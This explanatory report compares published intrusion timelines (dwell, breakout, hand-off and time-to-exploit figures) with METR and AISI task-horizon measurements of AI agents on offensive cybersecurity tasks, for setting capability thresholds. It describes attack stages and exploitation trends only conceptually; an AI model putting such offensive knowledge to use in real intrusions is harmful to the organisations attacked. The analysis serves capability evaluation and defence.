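# Real Intrusion Timelines and AI Task Horizon Thresholds in Cybersecurity

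## What do intrusion timelines and AI task horizons measure?

An intrusion timeline records when an intruder broke into a computer network, when they reached a second machine, and when someone noticed. Security firms compile these timelines from the cases they investigate and publish averages every year. An AI agent is a model that works with software tools over many steps without a person guiding each one. Its task horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Both measures are given in hours and days, so people may be inclined to compare them directly.

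Intrusion timelines measure elapsed time, while AI task horizons measure hours of expert work, so the two can't be compared directly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intrusions went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Those 14 days, or 336 hours, include nights, weekends and any stretch in which the intruder did nothing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of cybersecurity tasks, six of which it rates at eight to twelve hours of expert work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Because those hours are all work, solving a twelve-hour task doesn't mean that the model has covered one twenty-eighth of a typical intrusion.

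### One ransomware intrusion, stage by stage

In 2025, for example, Nevada's state government suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand payment for the key. NDTV's *Cyberattack In Nevada Started In May But Only Discovered In August* traces the entry to a state employee who downloaded malicious software by mistake. The software was a tampered copy of an administration tool, delivered through a malicious search advertisement, according to Particle.news' *Nevada Details Statewide Ransomware Attack*, which dates the entry to May 14 and the encryption to August 24. The tool left a backdoor, a hidden way back in, which stayed in place after the original malware was gone.

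By August, the intruder was moving across the state's systems through encrypted connections and remote desktop sessions and had reached the server that holds passwords, according to Audacy's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The intruder packed sensitive files into an archive, but investigators found no proof that the archive left the network. The intruder then wiped logs and deleted backups before starting the encryption. The state paid no ransom and took 28 days to recover, according to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025).

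Security people usually describe a sequence like this as a "kill chain", a term that three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin borrowed from military targeting. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divide an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching a target.
2. Weaponization: building the malicious file.
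3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: making it run, by way of a software flaw or by fooling a user.
5. Installation: leaving something behind that keeps the door open.
6. Command and control: a connection from the infected machine back to the intruder.
7. Actions on objectives: whatever the intruder came for.

The stages are called a chain because the intruder has to get through all of them, so a defender who blocks any one stops the attack.

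The Nevada intrusion fits this scheme, but unevenly. The tampered tool, the advertisement, the employee's click and the backdoor make up stages two to five, which may have taken very little time once the advertisement was running. There may have been no reconnaissance of Nevada in particular, since an advertisement reaches whoever happens to search. Nearly everything that happened in the three months after the backdoor was installed falls into stage seven.

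ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, divides that last stage more finely. It groups behaviour by the intruder's immediate purpose, which it calls a tactic. The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics for company and government networks and 227 techniques under them. In these terms, the Nevada intruder moved from initial access and persistence to credential access (the password server), lateral movement (the remote desktop sessions), collection (the archive) and impact (the deleted backups and the encryption), with some stealth along the way. Below, "stages" refers to the steps in both schemes, from reconnaissance through first access, spread and evasion to the final goal.

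### Where the four clocks start and stop

Incident responders time parts of this sequence with four different clocks.

| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-exploit | Release of a patch for a software flaw | First known exploitation of that flaw |
| Breakout time | First access to the network | Movement onto another machine |
| Hand-off time | First access by one criminal group | Transfer of that access to a second group |
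| Dwell time | First sign of compromise | Detection |

Time-to-exploit is measured for a flaw, while the other three measures apply to an intrusion. It is negative when attackers use a flaw before the vendor has a patch, and Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the patch and an n-day if they first exploit it afterwards. The date of first exploitation is uncertain. In an earlier count, Google Cloud analysts used the first reported exploitation and warned that attackers may have started sooner without anyone noticing. The Nevada intrusion has no time-to-exploit because the attacker got in through a download, not a flaw. Many ransomware cases do have one, since the intruder got in through a confirmed or suspected flaw in a third of those that Google Cloud analysed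 for 2025.

In the Nevada intrusion, breakout time would run from May 14 until the intruder first moved from the employee's machine to another, which had happened by August. That may be very slow by criminal standards. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes.

Hand-off time applies only when one group specialises in getting into networks and a second takes over the access to carry out the ransomware attack. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 22 seconds for 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets. Now it often installs the second group's preferred tools during the initial infection, which gives the second group a working connection almost at once. The 22 seconds measure how quickly access changed hands, and the second group may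 not begin hands-on work until days later.

Reed (2023) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection. Nevada's was 102 days, about seven times the median, if the state noticed the intrusion on the day of the encryption. In ransomware cases, dwell time often measures neither how long an attack needs nor how good defenders are at catching intruders, because many attackers reveal themselves. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant handled, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Spies, by contrast, try to stay hidden for as long as they can.

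Adding or subtracting the published figures as though they came from one attack would also be a mistake. Breakout and hand-off times both start at first access and usually fall within the dwell time. The averages come from different firms with different clients, and some are means while others are medians.

### Labour time and elapsed time

All the clocks measure elapsed time, which is the calendar time between two events. Labour time is the skilled human work that a job takes, excluding waiting. Suppose an intruder works for two hours on Monday, one on Thursday and three on Saturday night. The labour time is six hours, and the elapsed time is more than five days. If two intruders instead work at the same time for three hours, the labour time is still six hours but the elapsed time is three. Elapsed time can therefore be far longer than labour time, or shorter, and a date range alone does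 not show which.

Some of the waiting is deliberate. *The Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026*, which covers 661 cases from 70 countries, found that ransomware activity peaks outside business hours, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). An intruder who is ready at noon but waits until the office is empty adds half a day to the dwell time without doing any more work. The 22-second hand-off figure, by contrast, understates the work because it excludes the time spent building and testing the tools that make such a fast transfer possible.

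The 102 days in Nevada are 2,448 hours. The work done in that time might have taken a few dozen hours or several hundred, and the start and end dates don't show which.

### How evaluators compute a task horizon

The task horizon is based on labour time. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method in three steps.

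The researchers first timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts. The 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ranged from about a second (identifying which file is a shell script) to 30 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. If there are several, the researchers take the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For example, successes at one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.

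Next, AI agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and each run counted as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent, which gives the probability of success as a function of the task's length. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

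where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. When t equals h the fraction t/h is 1, and p is one half whatever the value of b.

An agent with h = 4 hours and b = 1 succeeds 50% of the time on a four-hour task. On a one-hour task, t/h is 1/4, so p = 1/1.25, or 80%. On a 16-hour task, t/h is 4, so p = 1/5, or 20%. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour, and both are points on the same curve. With b = 2, its success rate would fall more sharply, from 94% at one hour to 6% at 16 hours.

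For a steepness b and a 50% horizon h, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between roughly 0.8 and 1, so a steepness of about 1 is realistic. A quoted horizon therefore depends a good deal on the success percentage chosen.

### What a horizon does and does not tell you

METR (2026) describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace at a 50% success rate. The agent's own running time isn't part of the calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a four-hour task in forty minutes or in ten, and its horizon would be the same. A defender therefore couldn't use even a perfectly measured horizon to determine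 whether an agent would beat the 29-minute breakout average.

Repeating a short task many times also doesn't make it a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on what the earlier steps revealed, as in debugging a complicated system. Intrusions contain both kinds of work. Checking ten thousand internet addresses for the same weakness can be a short task even if it takes a person weeks, while working out how an unfamiliar network fits together is probably a long one.

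The 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as over attempts. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. METR's testers had no prior familiarity with each task, like a new contractor. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. An intruder on the first day in an unfamiliar network is arguably in the contractor's position, while one who has been reading the victim's files for a month is closer to the maintainer's. The same job could therefore count as a long task early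 in an intrusion and a short one later.

Horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The smooth curve is also a simplification. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates,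 because valid human timings were missing.

Horizons also differ between fields, sometimes by orders of magnitude, so the relevant horizons for intrusions are those measured on cybersecurity tasks. In 2025, Peters applied the method to five sets of offensive tasks. Most of the human times were estimates, and the rest came from hacking competitions, which record how long the first successful team took. Teams can split a problem or work on several at once, so that figure is closer to elapsed time than to labour time. The same confusion between elapsed and labour time occurs with AI.

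AISI has a larger programme of the same kind, which uses measured expert times for over a third of its tasks and expert estimates for the rest. In AISI's example of how to read a result, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's. That condition matters a lot for real attacks, because AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills an attack needs.

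AI developers can use these readings to set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. A task horizon is one of the few measures of ability that could be written into a threshold as a number. But unless that number is tied to the work that real attacks require, the threshold could trigger expensive safeguards long before an agent is dangerous, or fail to trigger them once it is.

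## How long do real intrusions take?

Criminals who want a ransom usually finish within days or weeks, while spies often stay for months. The 14-day median dwell time for 2025 falls between the two and describes neither well. The shorter times that security firms publish, such as breakout times in minutes, come mostly from criminal cases and don't show how fast spies work.

### Dwell time in crime and espionage

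Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on the investigations behind the 14-day median dwell time, which was up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the North Korean government. The IT worker cases are harder to compare with the rest because the workers' dwell time is the length of their employment. They don't have to break in, since the employer gives them an account, and they earn more the longer they stay.

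In ransomware cases, the median was nine days. Kutscher also gives the spread behind these medians:

| Time undetected | All cases | Ransomware | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |

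About one case in nine went unnoticed for more than six months, and about one in 17 for more than a year. No ransomware case went unnoticed that long, but the ransomware column probably covers few cases. All its percentages are multiples of 1/27, so it may include only 27 or 54 intrusions, and a handful of unusual ones could shift the median by days.

The 14-day median falls in the second row, which holds only a fifth of the cases, so a defender who planned for a two-week intrusion would be preparing for a fairly uncommon case. Twice as many intrusions ended within a week, and nearly twice as many lasted more than a month.

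The last column combines espionage with payment fraud, data theft and intrusions by groups whose goal nobody could establish, and two fifths of its cases ended within a week. The best evidence for two populations is therefore the difference between the median durations, which were nine days for ransomware and 122 days for espionage. The populations also overlap. More than a fifth of the ransomware intrusions lasted longer than a month, as Nevada's did, and Kutscher mentions criminals in the Asia-Pacific region who studied their victims for months before diverting a payment.

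The longest dwell times come from spies who hide on systems that nobody monitors. A suspected Chinese espionage group placed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances that can't run the monitoring software companies install on ordinary computers. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. That figure is a mean, so a few intrusions of several years may have raised it, and it isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median. But ransomware intrusions are so much shorter that the choice of average hardly matters. A suspected Iranian group that mainly targets aerospace and defence companies kept its access to some victims for about two years.

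If criminal and espionage intrusions are two separate populations, a change in their mix can shift the overall median even when no attacker gets faster or slower. Suppose that criminal intrusions last from zero to 20 days, with every length equally common, and that every espionage intrusion lasts more than 100 days. The overall median is about 11 days if espionage makes up 10% of the cases, and about 14 days if it makes up 30%.

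Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacking groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8%. That supports the explanation but doesn't show that the change in the mix of attackers accounts for the whole rise.

### Why better detection shortens dwell time

Dwell time ends when somebody notices the intruder, so it doesn't measure how fast the intruder works. An intruder might need ten days to reach the files they want. The dwell time is three days if an alarm goes off on day three, but a year if nobody notices until the files turn up for sale a year after the break-in.

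This probably explains much of the long-term fall. The median in Kutscher's series was 416 days in 2011, 146 in 2015, 56 in 2019 and 10 in 2023. In 2011, 94% of victims learned of the intrusion from outsiders, whereas 52% found the first evidence themselves in 2025. The growth of ransomware may have contributed too, since a ransom demand reveals the intrusion and ends the dwell time.

Kutscher describes two criminal groups that entered the same company's network one after the other, both through the same access supplier. The first stole a large amount of customer data and deployed ransomware. The security team was on alert by the time the second arrived and removed it within two hours. The second group's dwell time was short because the defenders were alert, and there is no sign that the group worked faster.

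A comparison within one firm's caseload supports this. Sophos' Active Adversary Report, *Nowhere, man* (2026), covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Some came from a service that investigates after a victim calls for help, and the rest from one that monitors clients' networks continuously. The median dwell time was five days when victims called for help, two days on monitored networks and three days overall. Monitoring probably explains some of the gap, but clients who pay for it may also have better defences, and their provider may open cases over alarms that wouldn't prompt an unmonitored company to call for help.

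Sophos' three-day median is also consistent with the 14-day median. Of the organisations in Sophos' sample, 84% have fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% of the cases came from the monitoring service. Spies are probably less interested in small companies, so the sample may contain few of the long intrusions that raise the 14-day median.

### How quickly criminals spread through a network

Criminal breakouts took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, according to CrowdStrike (2026). That works out to a drop of about 40% in the average time, from roughly 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

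CrowdStrike's announcement gives no median and no number of intrusions, which makes the average hard to interpret. Breakout times can run to hours or days, so a few slow intruders can raise the average a lot. If nine intruders break out after five minutes and a tenth takes four hours and five minutes, the average is 29 minutes and the median is five. The typical criminal may therefore be much faster than the average.

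The 27-second figure is a record, so it can only fall as the company observes more intrusions, even if the typical intruder gets no faster. It is also a poor measure of how quickly a person can work. Twenty-seven seconds is too short to study an unfamiliar network, so the intruder presumably had scripts ready.

Breakout time leaves out intruders who never reach a second machine, either because they fail or because they don't need one. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes criminals who phone employees, trick them into giving up their logins and take data straight from the company's online services. One group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes without moving to another machine. CrowdStrike detected twice as many intrusions by phone in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, so breakout time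 may describe a shrinking share of criminal intrusions.

Reaching a second machine is also usually just a step towards something else. Sophos measures the time to a more demanding step, the first attempt to get into Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts and passwords. In its latest cases, attackers made that attempt a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. Sophos calls this 70% faster than the year before. If it means that the time fell by 70%, the earlier median was about 11 hours. Meanwhile, the time from that attempt to detection grew by 16%.

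The 22-second hand-off applies to even fewer cases. Two or more groups divided the work this way in 9% of the 2025 cases that Kutscher reports on, up from 4% in 2022. The first group often installs the second group's tools itself, so 22 seconds can be the time between two automatic downloads.

In one 2025 case that Kutscher describes, the hand-off to a second group came about 70 minutes after the first infection, almost 200 times the median. The second group started exploring the network about 45 minutes later. The attackers still stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware across the network. For a defender, the 115 minutes before the hands-on work began are probably more useful to know than the hand-off time.

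### Time to data theft and to ransom

Published times to data theft range from minutes to days. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 incidents, gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft "in the fastest cases", four times faster than the year before. FIR Risk's *E81* identifies these cases as the fastest quarter of attacks and gives 285 minutes for the previous year, which is consistent with the fourfold speedup. If 72 minutes does mark the fastest quarter, the other three quarters of attacks took longer.

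Sophos found that data theft came 78.83 hours after the start of the attack, about 66 times as long. Sophos doesn't say whether this is a mean or a median. Most of the difference probably comes from comparing fast cases with ordinary ones, though the two firms' clients may also attract different attackers. CrowdStrike mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes.

In Sophos' cases, defenders had about three days to stop the attackers before they stole data, but typically detected them 1.87 hours after the theft. The theft or encryption may have led to the detection, because copying large amounts of data and encrypting machines are harder to hide than looking around.

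The most direct evidence on time to ransom comes from ransomware cases in which the attackers announced themselves. Kutscher gives a median dwell time of five days for these cases, measured from the first sign of the intrusion to the encryption or the ransom demand. When victims discovered a ransomware intrusion themselves, the median was longer, at 12 days, even though early discovery should cut an attack short. This is probably because fast attackers finish before anyone can catch them, which leaves the slower ones for defenders to find. Five days would then be typical of attackers who reached their goal, but too short for those discovered while still working.

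The five-day figure may also miss the start of some intrusions. In 30% of the ransomware cases where investigators could establish the way in, the attackers used a foothold that another group had already gained. Kutscher notes that the ransomware data leave out the first group's work before the hand-off. This omission makes no difference when the hand-off takes 22 seconds, but a criminal who advertises access on an underground market may wait some time for a buyer.

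Some of the time is spent waiting, but it's hard to tell how much. In Sophos' cases, attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside business hours. Random timing would put about 70% there, if business hours run from eight to six on weekdays. For data theft, the share was 79%, only a little above chance.

The stronger evidence comes from 321 Sophos cases since 2023, in which 37% of attacks fell between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. local time, more than twice what an even spread over the day would give. Many attackers probably prefer an empty office, but some may be working normal hours in another time zone rather than deliberately waiting for night.

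When attackers steal data without encrypting anything, the ransom demand can come long after the theft. In 2025, a group broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software. Kutscher dates the first successful break-ins to August and the extortion emails to September. In such cases, the time to ransom depends on when the group chooses to contact its victims, which may be weeks after the technical work ended. These delays may become more common, since Palo Alto Networks found that extortion by encryption declined 15% from the year before.

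Publishing the stolen data takes longer still. Sophos reports that in nearly half of the ransomware cases with confirmed data theft, the data appeared in public within 19.5 days of the theft.

### How long campaigns last

The Oracle break-ins were part of a campaign, which Kutscher defines as a set of intrusions at several targets by attackers pursuing a single objective. Google began tracking 83 new campaigns in 2025. In one, criminals spent the first half of the year phoning employees at many companies to get at company data, and the ransom notes came later.

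A campaign can last half a year even when each intrusion in it takes minutes or days, so its length is a poor guide to how long any single intrusion takes. But timing each intrusion from the intruder's arrival misses the work of preparing tools and exploits, which attackers build once and then use on every victim.

Automation makes the omission larger. One criminal group compromised more than 300 software packages in a single day in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Its malware stole package maintainers' credentials and automatically republished infected versions. The attack averaged less than five minutes per package, but that excludes the time the group spent writing the malware.

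### What the samples leave out

These figures cover only detected intrusions. They leave out spies who are still inside a network or who left unnoticed. Long intrusions also reach the statistics late. A spy who got in at the end of December 2025 and stays for 393 days won't appear in anyone's count until 2027. If the number of such spies is growing, the current espionage median is too short.

Investigators may not find the beginning of a long intrusion. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, and the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted ten months longer than that. Dwell time is measured from the earliest surviving evidence, so for old intrusions it may be a lower bound. Missing logs affect short intrusions too. Sophos found firewalls that keep records for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours.

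The starting point can also be unclear when attackers log in with valid credentials. In 42% of Sophos' cases, investigators could establish only that the attackers had working credentials, which someone may have stolen months earlier and sold. The elapsed time could be hours or months, depending on whether the intrusion is defined as starting with the first login or the theft.

Each firm's data also comes mainly from its own clients, and some of the samples are small. In the Asia-Pacific region, the median dwell time rose from six days in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Kutscher's percentages for the region fit a sample of just 51 cases, so a few long espionage intrusions could account for much of the increase. The 2025 medians were 12 days in the Americas and 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

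The methods behind these reports also change. CrowdStrike's August report counts automated attacks, while earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. The new report shows intrusions rising by about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before. CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to attackers investing in more complex campaigns, but the two growth rates are hard to compare because the counting method changed.

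Finally, Google, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos all sell security products or services, and reports of fast attackers help sales. CrowdStrike's announcement of the 29-minute average ends with a link to a free trial. Each company therefore has a reason to lead with its most alarming figure, such as a record or the fastest cases, though this doesn't make the figures wrong. Figures are easier to judge when they come with a full distribution, like the dwell times in the table above, or with the underlying data, which Sophos publishes in redacted form.

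The firms also disagree about what is making attackers faster. Palo Alto Networks credits AI with shortening the time to data theft. Sophos, a competitor, verified only one attacker's use of generative AI in its cases for the year. That attacker used a fake video, which the recipient reported before it led to an intrusion.

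## How quickly are software flaws exploited, and how much work does that take?

Attackers got in through a software flaw in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, more often than by any other route, according to Kutscher. The mean time-to-exploit that year was minus seven days, which suggests that patches usually arrive too late, though the mean covers a small selection of flaws. Like the median dwell time, it can also shift with the mix of cases even if attackers get no faster.

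### How time-to-exploit became negative

Zero-days pull the mean down and n-days usually pull it up, while flaws with no known exploitation don't count at all.

The mean time from patch to exploitation can fall without any attacker becoming faster, if zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws. Suppose that attackers exploit every zero-day 25 days before its patch and every n-day 35 days after. If 60% of the exploited flaws are zero-days, the mean is 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 35, or −1 day. If 70% are zero-days, the mean is −7 days. These means match Mandiant's figures for 2024 and 2025, but the inputs here are invented.

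SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives a mean time to exploit of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. The mean fell to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Zero-days became a larger share of the sample over the same period. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 and found that attackers had used 58% of them before the patch. The share was 61% or 62% in the years before 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, and 70% in 2023. Google Cloud's count of zero-days fell from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024, then rose to 90 in 2025.

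Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives faster exploitation of n-days as one reason for the drop to five days, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2018–19 sample, attackers exploited about 29% of the n-days within a week of the patch and about 64% within a month. StackHawk (2026), a security company, quotes later Google figures of 29% within a week and 56% within a month, which fit the 41 n-days in the 2023 sample. Both samples are small, but they show no speed-up in the first month.

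The very slow cases disappeared from the later sample, perhaps because it couldn't have included them. The earlier sample included flaws from 2010 and 2012 that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2019. A single eight-year delay adds about 49 days to the mean of a 60-flaw sample. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, and Mandiant published its analysis in October 2024, so a delay of more than about 22 months couldn't appear in it. If Mandiant included the old flaws when it calculated the earlier mean of 63 days, some of the later fall comes from leaving such flaws out.

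### Why other counts disagree

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, instead counts from the day a flaw is published in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 2026* that VulnCheck saw the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before publication day, up from 23.6% in 2024.

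In the first half of 2026, the share fell back to 23.4% of 495 flaws, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) give the full spread:

| From CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
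| 32 days to 1 year | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| 4 years or more | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80, even though immediate exploitation became less common. More of the flaws were in the two rows between one day and one year, and fewer were over two years old.

A median of plus 80 days and a mean of minus seven days can both be right. VulnCheck includes every flaw first exploited in the period, however old it is. A third of those in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, including many in WordPress plugins. An investigator of large corporate breaches probably sees a different mix of flaws.

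The most alarming figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* quotes the site's median time to exploit as 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. StackHawk gives the 2026 figure as minus 23 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* repeats the site's forecast that the time is heading towards one minute.

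An early version of the Zero Day Clock used the earliest date from any of its sources, including published demonstrations of a flaw, and set negative values to zero. The later method, described in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, covers only flaws with confirmed exploitation and keeps most negative values. But 19% of the dates still come from public exploit code, which is used for older flaws whose first exploitation is poorly recorded.

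The publication of exploit code is a poor indicator of whether or when a flaw will be attacked. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public demonstration or exploit, 72% had no known exploitation, and Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* gives a median of three days from CVE publication to a functional exploit, and a mean of 21. Measuring the time to published code would therefore often give a short time for a flaw with no known attacks.

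Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, found two definitions of time to exploitation on the site, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with an available exploit. Jericho also objects to the starting date, because a CVE entry can appear well after the public first learns of a flaw. Suppose a company releases a patch on March 1, attackers exploit the flaw on March 10 and the CVE entry appears on March 20. The time to exploitation is nine days if measured from the patch but minus ten days if measured from the CVE entry, so an n-day is counted as a zero-day.

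Errors of this kind may explain why the site showed 320 zero-days for 2024 when VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on, listed 89. Jericho has an interest in the comparison because VulnDB competes with the site's sources, but Google's 2024 count of 78 is also much closer to VulnDB's.

Recent years also look faster than they are, because the slow cases haven't happened yet. The Zero Day Clock takes 74% of its exploitation dates from VulnCheck, but its zero-day share for 2026 is 68%, about three times VulnCheck's figure. It groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, so by mid-2026 its 2026 group can't include any flaws first exploited two years after they were numbered. If flaws that took more than 31 days to be exploited are removed from VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, the share exploited by publication day rises from 23% to 61%.

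StackHawk accepts that this bias exists but argues that it can't make the figure negative, which is true of a single flaw but not of an average. If attackers exploit half of a year's flaws ten days before publication and the other half 100 days after, the mean is 45 days. Anyone who calculates it in the first few weeks sees only the flaws exploited before publication and gets minus ten days.

Another measure is how long a flaw takes to join the list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the median fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025. This time depends partly on how quickly the agency updates its list.

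### How long systems stay exposed

Defenders patch flaws far too slowly, whichever side of these disputes is right. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully after detecting it, up from 32 the year before, according to the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 breach report, which CyberScoop quotes. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. The 43-day median may cover only completed patches, in which case the typical wait is longer.

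Even in well-run programmes, 60% to 70% of the instances of these flaws were still open after seven days, according to CISO Platform's summary of the report. Workload is a simpler explanation for the slowdown than AI, since the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch, up from 11. AI probably isn't the cause, because the data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out.

A system is exposed from the first exploitation of a flaw until its owner installs the patch. If attackers start seven days before the patch is released and the owner takes 43 days to install it, the system is exposed for 50 days, 43 of them after the release. If attackers start 30 days after the release, it is exposed for 13 days. These estimates are rough because Verizon counts the 43 days from when an organisation detects the flaw. But they suggest that most of the exposure to a typical zero-day could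 come after the patch is released.

More attackers may start exploiting a flaw after its patch is released. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software as a zero-day in 2025, and Help Net Security reports that three more exploited it after the patch. The later groups could attack organisations that the earlier ones had ignored.

On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank their patching by four factors: whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate exploitation, and how much damage it allows. The tightest deadline is three days, according to Garrity. That would reduce the exposure in the first example from 50 days to ten, and in the second to zero. No patching deadline can remove the seven days before the patch, so CISA also requires agencies in some cases to check whether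 an intruder had already got in. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal agencies, set December 7, 2026 as the date by which its matching rules become mandatory.

### How much work an exploit takes

A date of first exploitation doesn't show how many hours of work came before it. Attackers quickly exploited a 2023 flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was public. They took much longer to exploit a 2023 flaw in Fortinet's network security software, despite immediate publicity and public exploits. Mandiant attributes the delay to the Fortinet flaw being much harder to exploit reliably, because the target systems usually have several layers of protection.

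Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into something that gives an attacker control or access. A search for flaws may turn up nothing, and nobody knows in advance how long it will take. Searching also gets harder as other people find and fix the easy ones. Someone building an exploit already knows where the flaw is and can test each attempt, but has to get past any protections the target has.

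Searching for flaws is also easier to divide among people than building an exploit. A hundred people can search different parts of a program at once, with little need to talk to each other. Building an exploit often involves steps that depend on earlier ones, so it's closer to one long task in METR's sense, while a search is closer to many short ones.

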